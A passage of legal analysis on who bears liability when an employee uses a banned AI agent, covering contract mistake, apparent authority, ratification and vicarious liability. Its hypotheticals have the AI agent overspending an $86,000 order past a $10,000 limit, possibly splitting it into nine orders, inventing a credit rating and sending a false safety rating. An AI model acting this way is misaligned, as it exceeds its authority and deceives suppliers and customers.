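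Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the judges examined what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to profit from such a mistake. They found no unconscionable conduct. He had needed some price in the system so that the software would keep running when there were few orders.

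The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, so that the same input always produced the same output. The judges could therefore trace its behavior to Boonen's choices. An AI agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same request, and the model's developers will know nothing about the clerk's supplier. But the judges also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which would better describe the clerk.

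In the purchasing example, however, the company would be the party claiming a mistake, so a court following *Quoine* would look mainly at what the supplier knew. If an employee at the supplier's order desk realized the quantity was wrong and kept quiet, the company would have a reasonable case. If the supplier's software accepted the order automatically, the court would look at what the people who programmed or ran that software knew.

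The mistake also generally has to concern a term of the contract, not a party's reason for agreeing to it. The judges cited *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. If the clerk asked for 100 parts and the AI agent ordered 1,000, the mistake concerns a term. If the clerk left the quantity to the AI agent and it overestimated how many the company needed, the mistake concerns only the reason for ordering that many, and the law of mistake would probably not help.

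The company has one good way to distinguish *Quoine*. The judges refused to consider what human traders would have agreed to face to face, because both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm and neither had bargained for a chance to review the result. In the purchasing example, the clerk chose to use the AI agent even though the company had prohibited it.

### The British regulator's comparison with an employee

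The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a stricter position. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

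The CMA's guidance is not a court ruling, and it concerns consumers, so it would not help the supplier. It is also written for businesses that have decided to use an AI agent. It advises them to test the agent before deployment, have a person check its decisions and correct its prompts quickly when something goes wrong, none of which a company can do if it doesn't know about the agent.

But the comparison with an employee could still hurt the company. If a business is responsible under consumer law for what its staff tell customers, the CMA may not need to treat the AI agent as the company's, because it could start with the clerk, whose name was on the message. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Katie Hass, director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, compared companies that blame a chatbot with those that used to blame a rogue salesperson, and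 did not accept the excuse. A clerk using a forbidden AI agent is more like the rogue salesperson than Air Canada's chatbot was.

### A false rating from the clerk's mailbox

Air Canada, the Hangzhou provider, Quoine and B2C2 had all chosen the software at issue in their cases. If the customer in the purchasing example brought a claim like the one in *Moffatt*, the duty of care would be the easiest part to carry over, because it came from the commercial relationship between company and customer, which exists no matter who installed the software.

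The clerk's customer would need a different basis for reliance from Moffatt's. Moffatt could reasonably trust the chatbot because Air Canada had put it on its own website. The customer received an e-mail from a real employee at a company address, and may have had no idea that software wrote it. The company would therefore also find it hard to use the Hangzhou court's view of reliance, because Liang knew that the promise came from a machine and had seen warnings that it could be wrong. The company's better argument would be that nobody should rely on a purchasing clerk for a safety rating, which would be equally true if the clerk had written the message.

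Carelessness is the hardest part for the customer to prove. Rivers faulted Air Canada for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but a company can't check the accuracy of software it doesn't know about. The customer would instead have to argue negligent supervision, or vicarious liability for the clerk's carelessness in letting an AI agent answer customers.

English law appears to take the same approach. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which coordinates statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on harm caused by AI. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. But an employer can be vicariously liable when a human employee acts wrongfully while using one.

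The taskforce also found no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the taskforce thought a company could be liable for AI-generated statements it had adopted, authorized or held out as its own. The company in the purchasing example neither authorized the AI agent nor presented it to customers. It could still adopt the false rating later, for instance if a manager forwarded the message from the clerk's sent mail to another customer as the company's answer.

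## CSX v. Recovery Express: orders and contracts sent from a company account

The supplier in the purchasing example has an $86,000 order sent from the clerk's work email address, and it must show that the order binds the company as well as the clerk. In a 2006 lawsuit about scrap railcars, a federal judge in Boston considered how much a work email address proves.

### An address at recoveryexpress.com

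In August 2003, Albert Arillotta e-mailed CSX Transportation, which was selling railcars it no longer used, and offered to buy some for scrap. He wrote that he was "from interstate demolition and recovery express", and his address ended in recoveryexpress.com. According to *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), a decision of the federal trial court for Massachusetts, Arillotta was a partner in Interstate Demolition, a new company that shared an office with Recovery Express. Two of Recovery's officers had a personal interest in Interstate and let it use Recovery's phones, fax machines and, apparently, e-mail. Recovery said Arillotta had never worked for it.

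Arillotta got the railcars, and CSX sent Interstate invoices for $115,757.36. An officer of Recovery saw the invoices and tried several times to reach Len Whitehead, who had handled the sale for CSX. Whitehead didn't call her back until Arillotta's check bounced, apparently because Arillotta had told him not to speak to her. Interstate went out of business, and CSX pursued Recovery for the money.

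CSX relied on apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the third party's reasonable belief in someone's authority must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys its wishes. Judge William Young therefore ignored everything Arillotta had supplied himself, including the office address, the phone number and his claim to represent Recovery. The only act by Recovery that Whitehead knew of before the sale was giving Arillotta an e-mail address. Judge Young held that it was unreasonable to rely on that alone, because otherwise, he wrote, every employee with a company address, "down to the night watchman", could make the same contracts as the president.

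*Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent* (Gelman, 2006) described *CSX* as apparently the first ruling on the question. Judge Young drew on older cases about business cards, letterhead and company cars. In one of them, a company credit card, business cards with the company's logo and an appearance in its advertising were not enough even in combination. He also cited two cases with the opposite outcome. In the first, a man's business card named him as vice president, and he had met the other side and negotiated the terms. In the second, two businesses shared a website and e-mail addresses and behaved as a single sales team.

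If a court sorted the evidence in the purchasing example the same way, much of the AI agent's e-mail would not count as a manifestation by the company. A signature that reads "Purchasing Department" and a sentence assuring the supplier that a manager has approved the budget both come from the clerk or the software.

But the clerk does work in purchasing, while Arillotta had no job at Recovery. According to a Restatement comment quoted by a court in OpenCasebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a principal's manifestations may include placing someone in a position that leads third parties to expect the person to have the authority that goes with it. The supplier has to know about the position, though, and Judge Young noted that nothing showed Whitehead knew Arillotta's title. A supplier that found the clerk listed as the purchasing contact on the company's website therefore has a stronger case than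 one that read the same title at the bottom of an e-mail.

*CSX* is one trial judge's decision on unusually bad facts for the seller, and other courts don't have to follow it. Judge Young thought CSX should have been more suspicious of an unsolicited, poorly written e-mail from a stranger. An AI agent's order would probably be better written, so the supplier would lose that warning sign, but it would still know it was shipping a large order to someone it had never dealt with.

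### Employees who clicked "I agree"

In *National Auto Lenders, Inc. v. Syslocate, Inc.* (2010), a federal judge in Florida considered a case involving people who actually worked for the company. National Auto Lenders finances car purchases and used GPS trackers to find the cars of borrowers who stopped paying. It bought 2,450 trackers from SysLOCATE and its partner DriveOK, and claimed that defects in many of them cost it about $2.5 million.

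While the two sides negotiated, SysLOCATE put a license agreement on the website where National tracked its cars. Users had to click to accept it before they could log in, and its terms would have limited what National could recover. National told its staff to stay off the site. It also told SysLOCATE that only three named executives could make agreements on National's behalf.

Procon, which took over SysLOCATE, posted more agreements in the spring of 2009. National rejected one of them in writing. In May Procon posted two others, which applied retroactively and required all disputes to go to mediation and arbitration. Ralph Long, who worked for National, accepted one on 29 May, and three days later a colleague accepted the other. Both agreements then disappeared from the website. National's executives learned of them only when Procon cited them in court.

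Judge Marcia Cooke held that neither click bound National. The sellers knew who could sign for National, and they knew that ordinary staff had to click "accept" to do their jobs. The Eleventh Circuit agreed in *National Auto Lenders, Inc. v. Syslocate, Inc.* (2011), an unpublished decision. The sellers argued that Long had corresponded with them about related agreements and called himself a manager. The court was willing to assume that this gave him some apparent authority, but held that National's warnings made it unreasonable for the sellers to rely on that authority in this dispute. A third party can't rely on apparent authority after facing "circumstances adequate to put him on inquiry" about whether the authority is real.

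An AI agent that accepts a supplier's terms at checkout does much what Long did. It has to click to finish its task, and nobody senior at the company sees the terms. But National won because it had warned the sellers, and the judges gave little weight to its instruction to staff. If a company's ban on AI agents appears only in the employee handbook, a supplier has no reason to know of it. A letter telling suppliers that any order above $10,000 needs a manager's written confirmation would protect the company more, because a supplier can check for a confirmation but usually can't tell whether software wrote an e-mail.

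### An order within the clerk's limit

If the AI agent had ordered only $8,000 of parts, the supplier could try to show actual authority. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, a legal agent has actual authority if, when acting, the legal agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act. Section 2.02 extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In an example from OpenCasebook, a boss gives an assistant $5 for a cup of coffee, and the assistant charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the boss's account. The assistant probably has no actual authority, because nobody could reasonably understand the request as permission to buy the machine. Similarly, the clerk could not reasonably read a $10,000 limit as permission to spend $86,000.

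An $8,000 order is within the limit, but the clerk placed it by a forbidden method. According to a comment to section 2.02, quoted in a notice by the American Law Institute (2018), someone who asks for a thing normally also wants the legal agent to take the necessary steps and "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". The ban rules out any implied permission to use an AI agent, but the clerk may still have had authority to buy the parts. Section 8.09 separates a legal agent's duty to stay within its authority from its duty to obey instructions. The ban looks more like an instruction about how to do the job, so the clerk can break it and still make a valid purchase.

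A company could write a stricter ban saying that no order is the company's unless a person placed it. Even then, the company would probably have to pay a supplier that had never heard of the rule and knew the clerk as the company's buyer. The supplier would have a good argument from apparent authority, because $8,000 is an ordinary amount for that job.

The AI agent might also split the purchase into nine orders of about $9,550 each. The clerk's actual authority for these orders depends on how a reasonable clerk would understand the limit. Few clerks would think it let them spend $86,000 in an afternoon by splitting the purchase into nine orders. The supplier could have a stronger case for apparent authority if the orders reached it separately and each looked routine.

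A small order can include major commitments. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009, reproduced in OpenCasebook), a son signed his mother's nursing-home papers with her general approval. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission, but not an optional arbitration agreement. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that accepts a supplier's compulsory terms on an $8,000 order probably binds the company to them. If the agent also ticks a box for a three-year service plan, the company has a fair argument that the clerk never had authority to buy one.

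The phrase "at the time of taking action" is hard to apply to an AI agent, because the clerk may be asleep when it places the order. This doesn't matter for the $86,000 order, which the clerk could never reasonably have thought was permitted. It matters more when the company changes its instructions. Suppose the company tells the clerk on Tuesday that the limit is now $5,000, and the AI agent places an $8,000 order on Wednesday under last week's settings. Under Section 3.10, a revocation takes effect once the legal agent has notice of it, so Wednesday's order is outside the clerk's actual authority even though nobody had updated the software's settings.

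### When tolerated use becomes permission

A company that knows about an AI agent and does nothing can become unable to rely on its ban. DeMott's *Ratification* quotes another comment to section 2.02, under which a principal's acquiescence in similar earlier acts helps to show what the legal agent could reasonably believe. Suppose the clerk's manager notices in March that software is writing the orders, says nothing, and approves the invoices all summer. By September the clerk can reasonably believe that the company no longer objects, despite the ban in the handbook, and therefore has implied actual authority.

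Frankfurt Kurnit applies similar reasoning to a user who repeatedly lets an AI agent carry out a type of task without stepping in. When an employee installed the agent, the relevant conduct is the company's conduct toward that employee.

The clerk gains only as much authority as the company has tolerated. A manager who approves $3,000 orders written by software can no longer object to the use of software, but the $10,000 limit still applies. If the manager also approved orders for $15,000 and $25,000 without comment, the clerk could argue that the company had stopped enforcing the limit. But an $86,000 order would still be more than three times the largest order the manager had approved.

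It also matters which employees knew, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn about matters within their own duties. This rule covers the manager who supervises the clerk's purchasing but not a colleague at the next desk. An IT technician who finds the AI agent and files a report is a harder case, because the technician is responsible for the software but not for the orders. General awareness that staff ignore the AI policy is even weaker evidence that the company knew what this clerk was doing, since it isn't about this clerk.

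A company's silence can also create apparent authority if the supplier sees it. In a 2013 Texas case summarized in the ICC Digital Library's *2013 LC Case Summaries*, the head of a freight company's Dallas office told a vendor's president that he had final authority to act for the company. The freight company's president was in the room, and the court found apparent authority. An AI agent could create a similar situation by copying the clerk's manager on its messages to the supplier. One unanswered copy is weak evidence of approval, because people skim or skip such messages. But after six months of copied orders and no objection, the supplier could reasonably conclude that the manager had accepted them.

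### New suppliers and old ones

A supplier will therefore usually need apparent authority to enforce an $86,000 order. A first-time supplier that has only the clerk's e-mail is close to CSX's position and would probably lose. Judge Young suggested that CSX could have protected itself by asking for a purchase order form. That precaution is less useful against an AI agent with access to the clerk's accounts, because the agent may be able to produce a genuine form in seconds. The form would be good evidence of authority if the company's purchasing system issues numbered orders only after an approval. A template that any employee can fill in is weaker evidence, closer to the letterhead in the older cases.

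A supplier that has dealt with the clerk for years is much better placed. If it has received orders of $60,000 to $90,000 from that mailbox and the company has paid for them, the payments are the company's own manifestations. The private $10,000 limit won't help the company, because the supplier had no way to know of it. Letting the company rely on that limit would slow down trade. Singapore Law Watch, in a chapter on agency, notes that if only actual authority counted, businesses would have to make inquiries before they dealt with each other's staff, which would raise their costs substantially.

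The clerk's past purchases have to be similar to the disputed order. If the largest was $9,000, the supplier should call the company to check an order more than nine times that size. The supplier and the company would then argue about what is normal in the trade, and a judge might leave that question to a jury.

Under section 3.11, apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, ending only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority continues. If the clerk resigns and the AI agent keeps ordering from an account that nobody closed, a regular supplier who hasn't heard about the resignation may still be able to hold the company to the orders.

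Sometimes the supplier doesn't know that a company is involved, for example when the AI agent checks out through the clerk's personal marketplace account. Agency law then calls the company an undisclosed principal. Under section 2.06, the company can't rely on private instructions that gave the clerk less authority than a third party who knew about the company would reasonably have expected. The limit could therefore fail here too if buyers in the clerk's job commonly spend such sums.

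A supplier without apparent authority has a fallback in estoppel, which section 2.05 covers. The supplier must have justifiably changed its position to its own detriment because it believed that the order was for the company's account. It must also show one of two things about the company:

- The company caused the belief, intentionally or carelessly.
- The company had notice of the belief, and notice that it might lead others to change their position, but took no reasonable steps to tell them the truth.

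According to the Restatement comment in OpenCasebook, estoppel does not require as close a fit as apparent authority does between what the principal did and what the third party believed. A first-time supplier might argue that the company was careless to let staff connect any software to its mail system. That argument is weak, because a court that found it unreasonable to rely on an e-mail address would probably not find the same reliance justifiable under estoppel.

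Notice is the more promising route. Suppose a manager discovers the order on Monday, along with a message from the supplier saying that it will start cutting the parts on Thursday. If nobody contacts the supplier before it cuts the parts, the company has a serious problem that the manager could have avoided with a short e-mail. The Recovery officer, by contrast, did try to reach CSX when she saw the invoices, though the railcars had gone by then.

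### Parts kept and parts returned

Even if nobody had authority to place the order, the company can bind itself by ratifying it. Under section 4.01, it can ratify expressly or through conduct from which others can reasonably assume it consents.

Under section 4.03, a company can ratify an act only if the person who acted was its legal agent or claimed to be. In *Flemming Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc.* (2018), three payday lenders received leads that a marketing firm had generated with illegal text messages. The Ninth Circuit held that the lenders could not have ratified the messages, because the firm had never claimed to act for them and had not heard of them. The clerk, however, is the company's legal agent, so if the AI agent's order counts as the clerk's, the company can ratify it. The same court has since loosened the requirement. Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification*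 (2019) reports that two of three judges held that ratification can create an agency relationship where none existed. The company would therefore take a risk if it kept the parts and argued that the software had never been its agent.

Under section 4.06, the principal must also have known the material facts when it ratified, or have been aware that it didn't know them. Courts word this requirement differently. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge. The North Carolina equivalent, the UNC School of Government's *Agency Ratification*, says a defendant has no duty to investigate, but jurors may find that it knew the facts if a person of ordinary intelligence would have worked them out.

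*Kristensen* adds that a principal takes the risk of its own ignorance if it knew facts that would make a reasonable person investigate but ratified without investigating. The court cites the Restatement's example of a principal who approves the purchase of a chandelier from an old building without inspecting it. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal is still bound by the purchase.

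In the purchasing example, a warehouse worker who shelves the parts has probably not ratified the order, because the worker doesn't know the price or the clerk's limit. A purchasing manager who reads the $86,000 invoice and tells the warehouse to keep the parts almost certainly has. The cases don't establish whether the manager must also know that software placed the order. The material facts are most likely the goods, the price and the other terms, so ignorance of the software would help the company only if the software had affected those terms, for instance by promising the supplier two years of exclusive business in return for a discount.

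Under Section 4.07, the company must ratify the whole act or none of it, so it can't easily keep $10,000 of parts, return the rest and insist that the contract covers only what it kept, unless the supplier agrees, as many would. According to DeMott, a principal that ratifies a contract also becomes answerable for the false statements its legal agent used to obtain it. If the AI agent invented a credit rating for the company to get better payment terms, the company becomes answerable for that false rating when it keeps the parts.

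Silence is harder to judge. Venable's overview of AI agent risks, *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, warns that unauthorized acts may bind a company if it leaves them "unchallenged". In DeMott's more careful account, a principal that merely stays silent after learning the facts has not consented, but a court may infer consent if the principal keeps the benefit, or if past dealings give the supplier reason to read silence as approval. A company that leaves $86,000 of parts in its warehouse for two months while it decides what to do would be relying on a very fine distinction between staying silent and keeping the benefit.

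While the company waits, it has something like a free option because, as DeMott points out, a principal can watch the market and ratify only if the deal turns out well. If the price of the parts rises by a fifth, for example, the company will want them after all. American law, unlike English law, lets the supplier protect itself by withdrawing at any time before the company ratifies. Lindley (2025), in *Delegated Contract Formation*, explains the American position by arguing that until ratification there is no contract, and the supplier's agreement has only the effect of an offer, open for a limited time.

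Sometimes the company has nothing left to return by the time it learns of the order. In *Martin v. Hickman*, an Arkansas case from 1897, a principal sold property that its legal agent had bought, and only then learned that the legal agent had exceeded its authority. The court held that the principal had not ratified the purchase by receiving the property and profiting from it. So if the factory has used the parts before anyone senior sees the invoice, the company has probably not ratified the order.

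The company would still face a claim for unjust enrichment, which requires a party to pay for a benefit it has no right to keep for free. CSX brought that claim too and lost, because it had no evidence that Recovery received the railcars or any money from them. This supplier could show that its parts are in the company's products. It would probably recover what the parts were worth to the company, which may be less than the price the AI agent agreed to.

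If the company rejects the order promptly and sends everything back, it owes nothing under ratification or unjust enrichment. But a regular supplier with a good case for apparent authority doesn't have to accept the return, because it already has a contract.

### What the clerk owes

When the order doesn't bind the company, the supplier can bring a claim against the clerk. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who purports to make a contract for someone else without the power to bind them gives the third party an implied warranty of authority, a promise that the authority exists. Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority* that this warranty arises automatically. An honest mistake is no defense, so it doesn't help the clerk that the AI agent misunderstood. The clerk avoids liability only if the company ratifies the order, the clerk had told the supplier that there was no such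 warranty, or the supplier knew that the clerk lacked actual authority.

Damages under section 6.10 include the benefit the supplier expected from the contract. If the parts cost the supplier $60,000 and it resells them for $70,000, it makes $10,000 instead of the $26,000 it expected, so the clerk owes $16,000 plus any extra costs. Some courts have used narrower language. The Florida District Courts of Appeal (1970) quoted an older rule that bases damages on "the injury resulting from the agent's want of power" rather than on the contract. A judge could read that as covering only the supplier's wasted expenses. Under either measure, the supplier won't collect the full amount if the clerk can't pay it.

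If the company is bound and has to pay a regular supplier, it could try to recover its loss from the clerk, because an employee who exceeds their authority breaches the duty in section 8.09. Ratification normally cancels that claim, but according to DeMott, American law makes an exception when the principal ratified only to avoid a loss, for example because it could not return custom-made parts.

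### If the supplier knew it was dealing with software

A supplier that knows an AI agent sent the order can still have a claim, since software can form contracts. But it can't treat the software as the company's legal agent, a role that Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, reserves for a "person or entity". The supplier has to believe that the clerk is authorized to buy these parts and to leave the ordering to software, and it has to trace both beliefs to the company.

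That is easy if the company has dealt with the supplier through automated ordering before. It is harder if the only sign is a footer saying that an AI assistant wrote the e-mail, because the footer comes from the software. The supplier could fairly reply that businesses now commonly use such tools and that it had no reason to suspect a ban. That reply would probably be enough for a routine $8,000 order.

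With $86,000 at stake, a supplier that knows it is dealing with an AI agent will find it harder to ignore other warning signs. If the agent orders nine times the usual quantity or requests a nonexistent part number, the supplier has more reason to suspect an error than if a person had sent the same message. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, it would have to ask the company before relying on the order. If the company had already told the supplier that it did not accept responsibility for orders from AI agents, the supplier would be in much the same position as Procon and would almost certainly lose.

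The supplier may also use software that accepts orders without human review. Section 2.03 requires a reasonable belief that the clerk had authority, but nobody at the supplier would have formed a belief about the clerk when the order was accepted. A court could follow *Quoine* and look at what the people who set up the supplier's system had in mind. If they programmed it to accept orders of any size from a customer's registered address, the supplier would have trouble showing that it relied on anything more than the address.

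## Lockhart and Morrison: harm done with forbidden tools or for private ends

The clerk's $10,000 limit doesn't affect the claim of the customer who received the false safety rating, because that customer isn't trying to enforce a contract. To hold the company vicariously liable, the customer has to show that the clerk committed a tort, such as carelessly giving false information, and did so within the scope of employment. The company will reply that it had forbidden the software, an argument courts have considered many times, mostly in cases about vehicles.

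### The carpenter's uninsured car

Stinson was a carpenter and handyman for the Canadian Pacific Railway in Toronto. In July 1938 his foreman sent him to another station to try a key Stinson had made for a lock there. The company kept small rail vehicles for such trips, and the foreman assumed he would take one. Stinson took his own car without telling anyone, and on the way he injured a child, Leonard Lockhart.

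The car was uninsured, and two company notices forbade staff to use uninsured cars on company business. The company issued the second notice after a telegraph messenger, whose bicycle was under repair, used a car and hit "a prominent citizen". The foreman had read both notices to his men and had once reprimanded Stinson for breaking the rule.

A jury found that Stinson had driven negligently and set damages at $10,000 for the child and $500 for the father. The trial judge held that the company did not have to pay, and an Ontario appeal court agreed by four judges to one. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously reversed them and held the company liable. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Canada, agreed with the Supreme Court in *Canadian Pacific Railway Company v. Leonard Lockhart* (1942).

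Lord Thankerton began with Stinson's job, which included traveling from building to building. The company let him travel by car if the car was insured, so it had forbidden only the lack of insurance. He relied on an older distinction between bans that "limit the sphere of employment" and bans that deal only with conduct inside it. The second type does not protect the employer, because an employer is liable for how its employees do their work as well as for the work it authorizes.

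Two features of the ruling weaken the position of a company that has banned AI agents. The trial judge had thought it important that the railway supplied other vehicles, but the railway still lost, so giving staff an approved AI tool probably wouldn't protect the company either. The railway also lost even though Lord Thankerton assumed in its favor that no superior had "winked at" breaches of the rule.

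### When a ban defines the job

The passage in *Lockhart* that most helps the company is Lord Thankerton's caveat that if the railway had absolutely forbidden Stinson to drive on the job, it "might well" have argued that he was there to do carpentry and that driving was outside his employment. The ban in the purchasing example is absolute, since the clerk may not install any AI agent, insured or not.

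An absolute ban did protect the employer in *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), decided by England's Court of Appeal. Mohammad Iqbal, a driver whose bus was blocked by a parked one at a garage, told his conductor, Carberry, to get an engineer to move it. Carberry had never driven a bus, but he tried to move it himself, couldn't stop it and trapped Iqbal between the two vehicles. London Transport had forbidden conductors ever to drive, both in notices and in its rule book. The court held that driving was outside Carberry's employment, so London Transport was not vicariously liable.

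Lord Justice Megaw reached that result "with some regret". He thought it odd that an employer could be liable for an employee who was defrauding it, but not for one who was disobediently trying to get a bus out on time.

However, the ban in *Iqbal* matched a division of labor. Drivers and engineers moved buses, and conductors sold tickets and looked after passengers. Megaw said he would have decided the case the same way if he had ignored the ban and looked only at a conductor's duties. If a judge ignored the ban on AI agents and looked only at the clerk's duties, the clerk's purchasing job would still include placing orders and writing e-mails. The ban doesn't give that work to anyone else.

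The company would have a better argument if the installation itself did the damage, for example if the program carried a virus that spread to a supplier's computers. Installing software is usually the IT department's job, much as moving the bus was the engineers' job. A customer misled by an e-mail is complaining about something closer to the clerk's ordinary work.

How broadly a judge describes the job can therefore decide the case. In *Ilkiw v Samuels* (1963), Lord Justice Diplock warned against dividing a truck driver's work into separate tasks such as driving and loading. He preferred to ask "what was the job on which he was engaged for his employer?" and to answer as a jury would. A jury would probably say that the clerk was dealing with the purchasing mail, not operating an AI agent.

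### The helper and the car

An AI agent composes the answer to the customer itself, so it is more like a person whom the employee allows to help than like Stinson's car, which did nothing until he drove it. In *Ilkiw*, a driver who had orders not to let anyone else drive allowed another man to move the truck without asking whether he knew how. The man didn't, and he injured the plaintiff. The Court of Appeal held the driver's employer liable because the driver had himself been careless in letting the man drive.

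English judges had used this reasoning for decades. In *Engelhart v. Farrant* (1897), the driver of a delivery cart left it with a boy whose only job was to deliver the parcels, and the boy drove it into a carriage. In *Ricketts v. Tilling* (1915), a bus driver sat beside the conductor and let him drive, and the bus mounted the pavement. Justice Subba Rao, dissenting in the Supreme Court of India's *Sitaram Motilal Kalal vs Santanuprasad Jaishankar Bhatt* (1966), explains both cases as holding the employer liable if the regular driver's carelessness was "an effective cause" of the accident, whoever was driving.

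The Supreme Court of Canada likewise held a company liable for a fatal collision that happened while its employee, Colby, sat in the front of a truck driven by another man. Colby's job included making sure the other man drove with reasonable care. The trial judge had awarded the victim's widow and three children $24,100.

Employers have also won helper cases. In *Beard v London General Omnibus Co* (1900), a conductor took a bus out while its driver was away and injured a man. LawTeacher's *Beard v London General Omnibus* (2021) presents it as a case about the burden of proof. The injured man had to show that driving was part of the conductor's job, and he had no evidence that it was. In *Sitaram*, the man who ran a taxi for its owner took the taxi's cleaner to a driving test, during which the cleaner crushed a lawyer's leg against a gate. Two of the three judges held that the owner was not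 liable because nobody had authorized the cleaner to drive and the man in charge was not in the taxi to control him.

The clerk resembles the driver in *Ilkiw* more than the one in *Beard*, because the clerk deliberately handed the work over. *Beard* would be a closer match if someone in payroll, with no purchasing duties, connected an AI agent that started ordering parts. The company could cite *Sitaram* if the AI agent works overnight, when the clerk isn't watching. But the cart driver in *Engelhart* was also absent, and his absence was what made him careless.

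The comparison with a human helper is limited because the customer can't sue the software, whereas the plaintiff in *Ilkiw* could sue the man at the wheel as well as the driver's employer. In law the AI agent is still a tool, like Stinson's car. The helper cases are more useful for judging whether the clerk took reasonable care. A clerk who didn't write the message may still have been careless in choosing the AI agent, instructing it or leaving it unsupervised.

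The ban is a weak defense on either comparison. The driver in *Ilkiw* broke an order not to let anyone else drive. In *Rose v Plenty* (1975), a milkman let children help on his round against his employer's orders, and one of them was injured. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable because the milkman was still acting within the scope of his job.

### The auditor's grudge

Andrew Skelton, a senior IT auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, also sold health supplements and used the company's mail room for that business without permission. In 2013 a package broke open there and spilled white powder, which caused a panic, and Morrisons gave him a verbal warning, as 12KBW's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* recounts. Skelton held a grudge against the company over the warning.

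That November, Morrisons had him send the payroll data of its entire workforce to its outside auditors, KPMG. He did so but kept a copy. Early in 2014 he put the data on a public file-sharing site, and later sent it anonymously to three newspapers. None published it, and one alerted Morrisons. Skelton received an eight-year prison sentence.

The leak affected about 100,000 employees, and 9,263 current and former employees sued. There was no evidence that they had lost money, so they claimed for distress. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held Morrisons vicariously liable, partly because they saw an unbroken chain of events from the day Morrisons gave Skelton the data to the leak. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding.

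The modern English test is whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee had authority to do that a court can "fairly and properly" regard it as done in the ordinary course of employment. Lord Reed, who wrote the judgment, held that publishing the data was not part of the activities Morrisons had entrusted to Skelton. His job had given him the opportunity to leak it, but neither that opportunity nor an unbroken chain of events was enough to meet the test. Skelton was also pursuing a vendetta, and Lord Reed considered it "highly material" whether he was acting on his employer's business or for personal reasons.

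Most employees who install an AI agent presumably want to finish their work sooner, so the company can't argue that the employee was pursuing a vendetta, as Skelton was. It could cite Lord Reed's point that Skelton had authority to send the data only to the auditors, since the clerk also had no authority to send 3,000 customer records to an outside service. But Stinson's employer lost even though nobody had authorized him to drive without insurance. Shaw's *Misunderstandings and doctrinal overgrowth* quotes Lord Reed as writing that the words "fairly and properly" do not invite judges to follow their "personal sense of justice". Judges have to take guidance from decided cases, so *Lockhart* remains relevant.

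The court added that an employer can in principle be vicariously liable when an employee breaches data-protection law. This wasn't necessary to its decision, but it gives the 3,000 customers a possible claim besides any based on the company's own data-protection duties.

### The American tests

Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or engaging in conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope when it is part of an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. A court might well decide *Iqbal* differently under this test, because Carberry was trying to get his employer's bus on the road.

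A legal agent counts as an employee under this section if the principal has the right to direct how the work is done. A ban on AI agents is an exercise of that right, so the company could not easily argue that its rule about how the clerk must work put the work beyond its control. Section 230 of the earlier Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) states explicitly that a forbidden act may still be within the scope of employment.

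Section 7.08 provides another basis for liability, one that suits false statements. A principal is vicariously liable for a tort that a legal agent commits while dealing with a third party on the principal's behalf, or purporting to, if the legal agent's apparent authority makes the tort possible or helps to conceal it. The legal agent need not intend to benefit the principal. The principal can therefore be liable when an employee lies to customers for private gain, a case that section 7.07 may exclude.

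The customer would have to show a reasonable belief, traceable to the company, that the clerk could speak about product safety. As in *CSX*, a company e-mail address would probably not be enough. A web page inviting customers to send the clerk product questions would be much stronger evidence.

### When nobody was careless

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and sometimes there may not be one. Suppose the clerk chose a well-regarded AI agent, tested it for a month and let it write drafts but not send them. Then an update from the developer turned on automatic sending, and the false rating went out while the clerk was asleep. The clerk may have taken every reasonable precaution.

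The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongful use of AI, but not for the AI system itself. That does not help the customer here. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce reasons that vicarious liability requires another person who is also liable. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised on the taskforce's statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it excludes data protection. The statement also excludes the formation of contracts by AI, so it is relevant to the false rating but not to the $86,000 order or the 3,000 records.

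The customer can't establish negligence merely by treating the AI agent's message as the clerk's own. A clerk who typed a safety rating without looking it up would have been careless, but an act can be someone's own without being negligent. A motorist whose brakes fail without warning, for example, was driving the car but may have driven it with perfect care. California's AB 316 stops the clerk from blaming the software's autonomy, but the customer must still prove carelessness.

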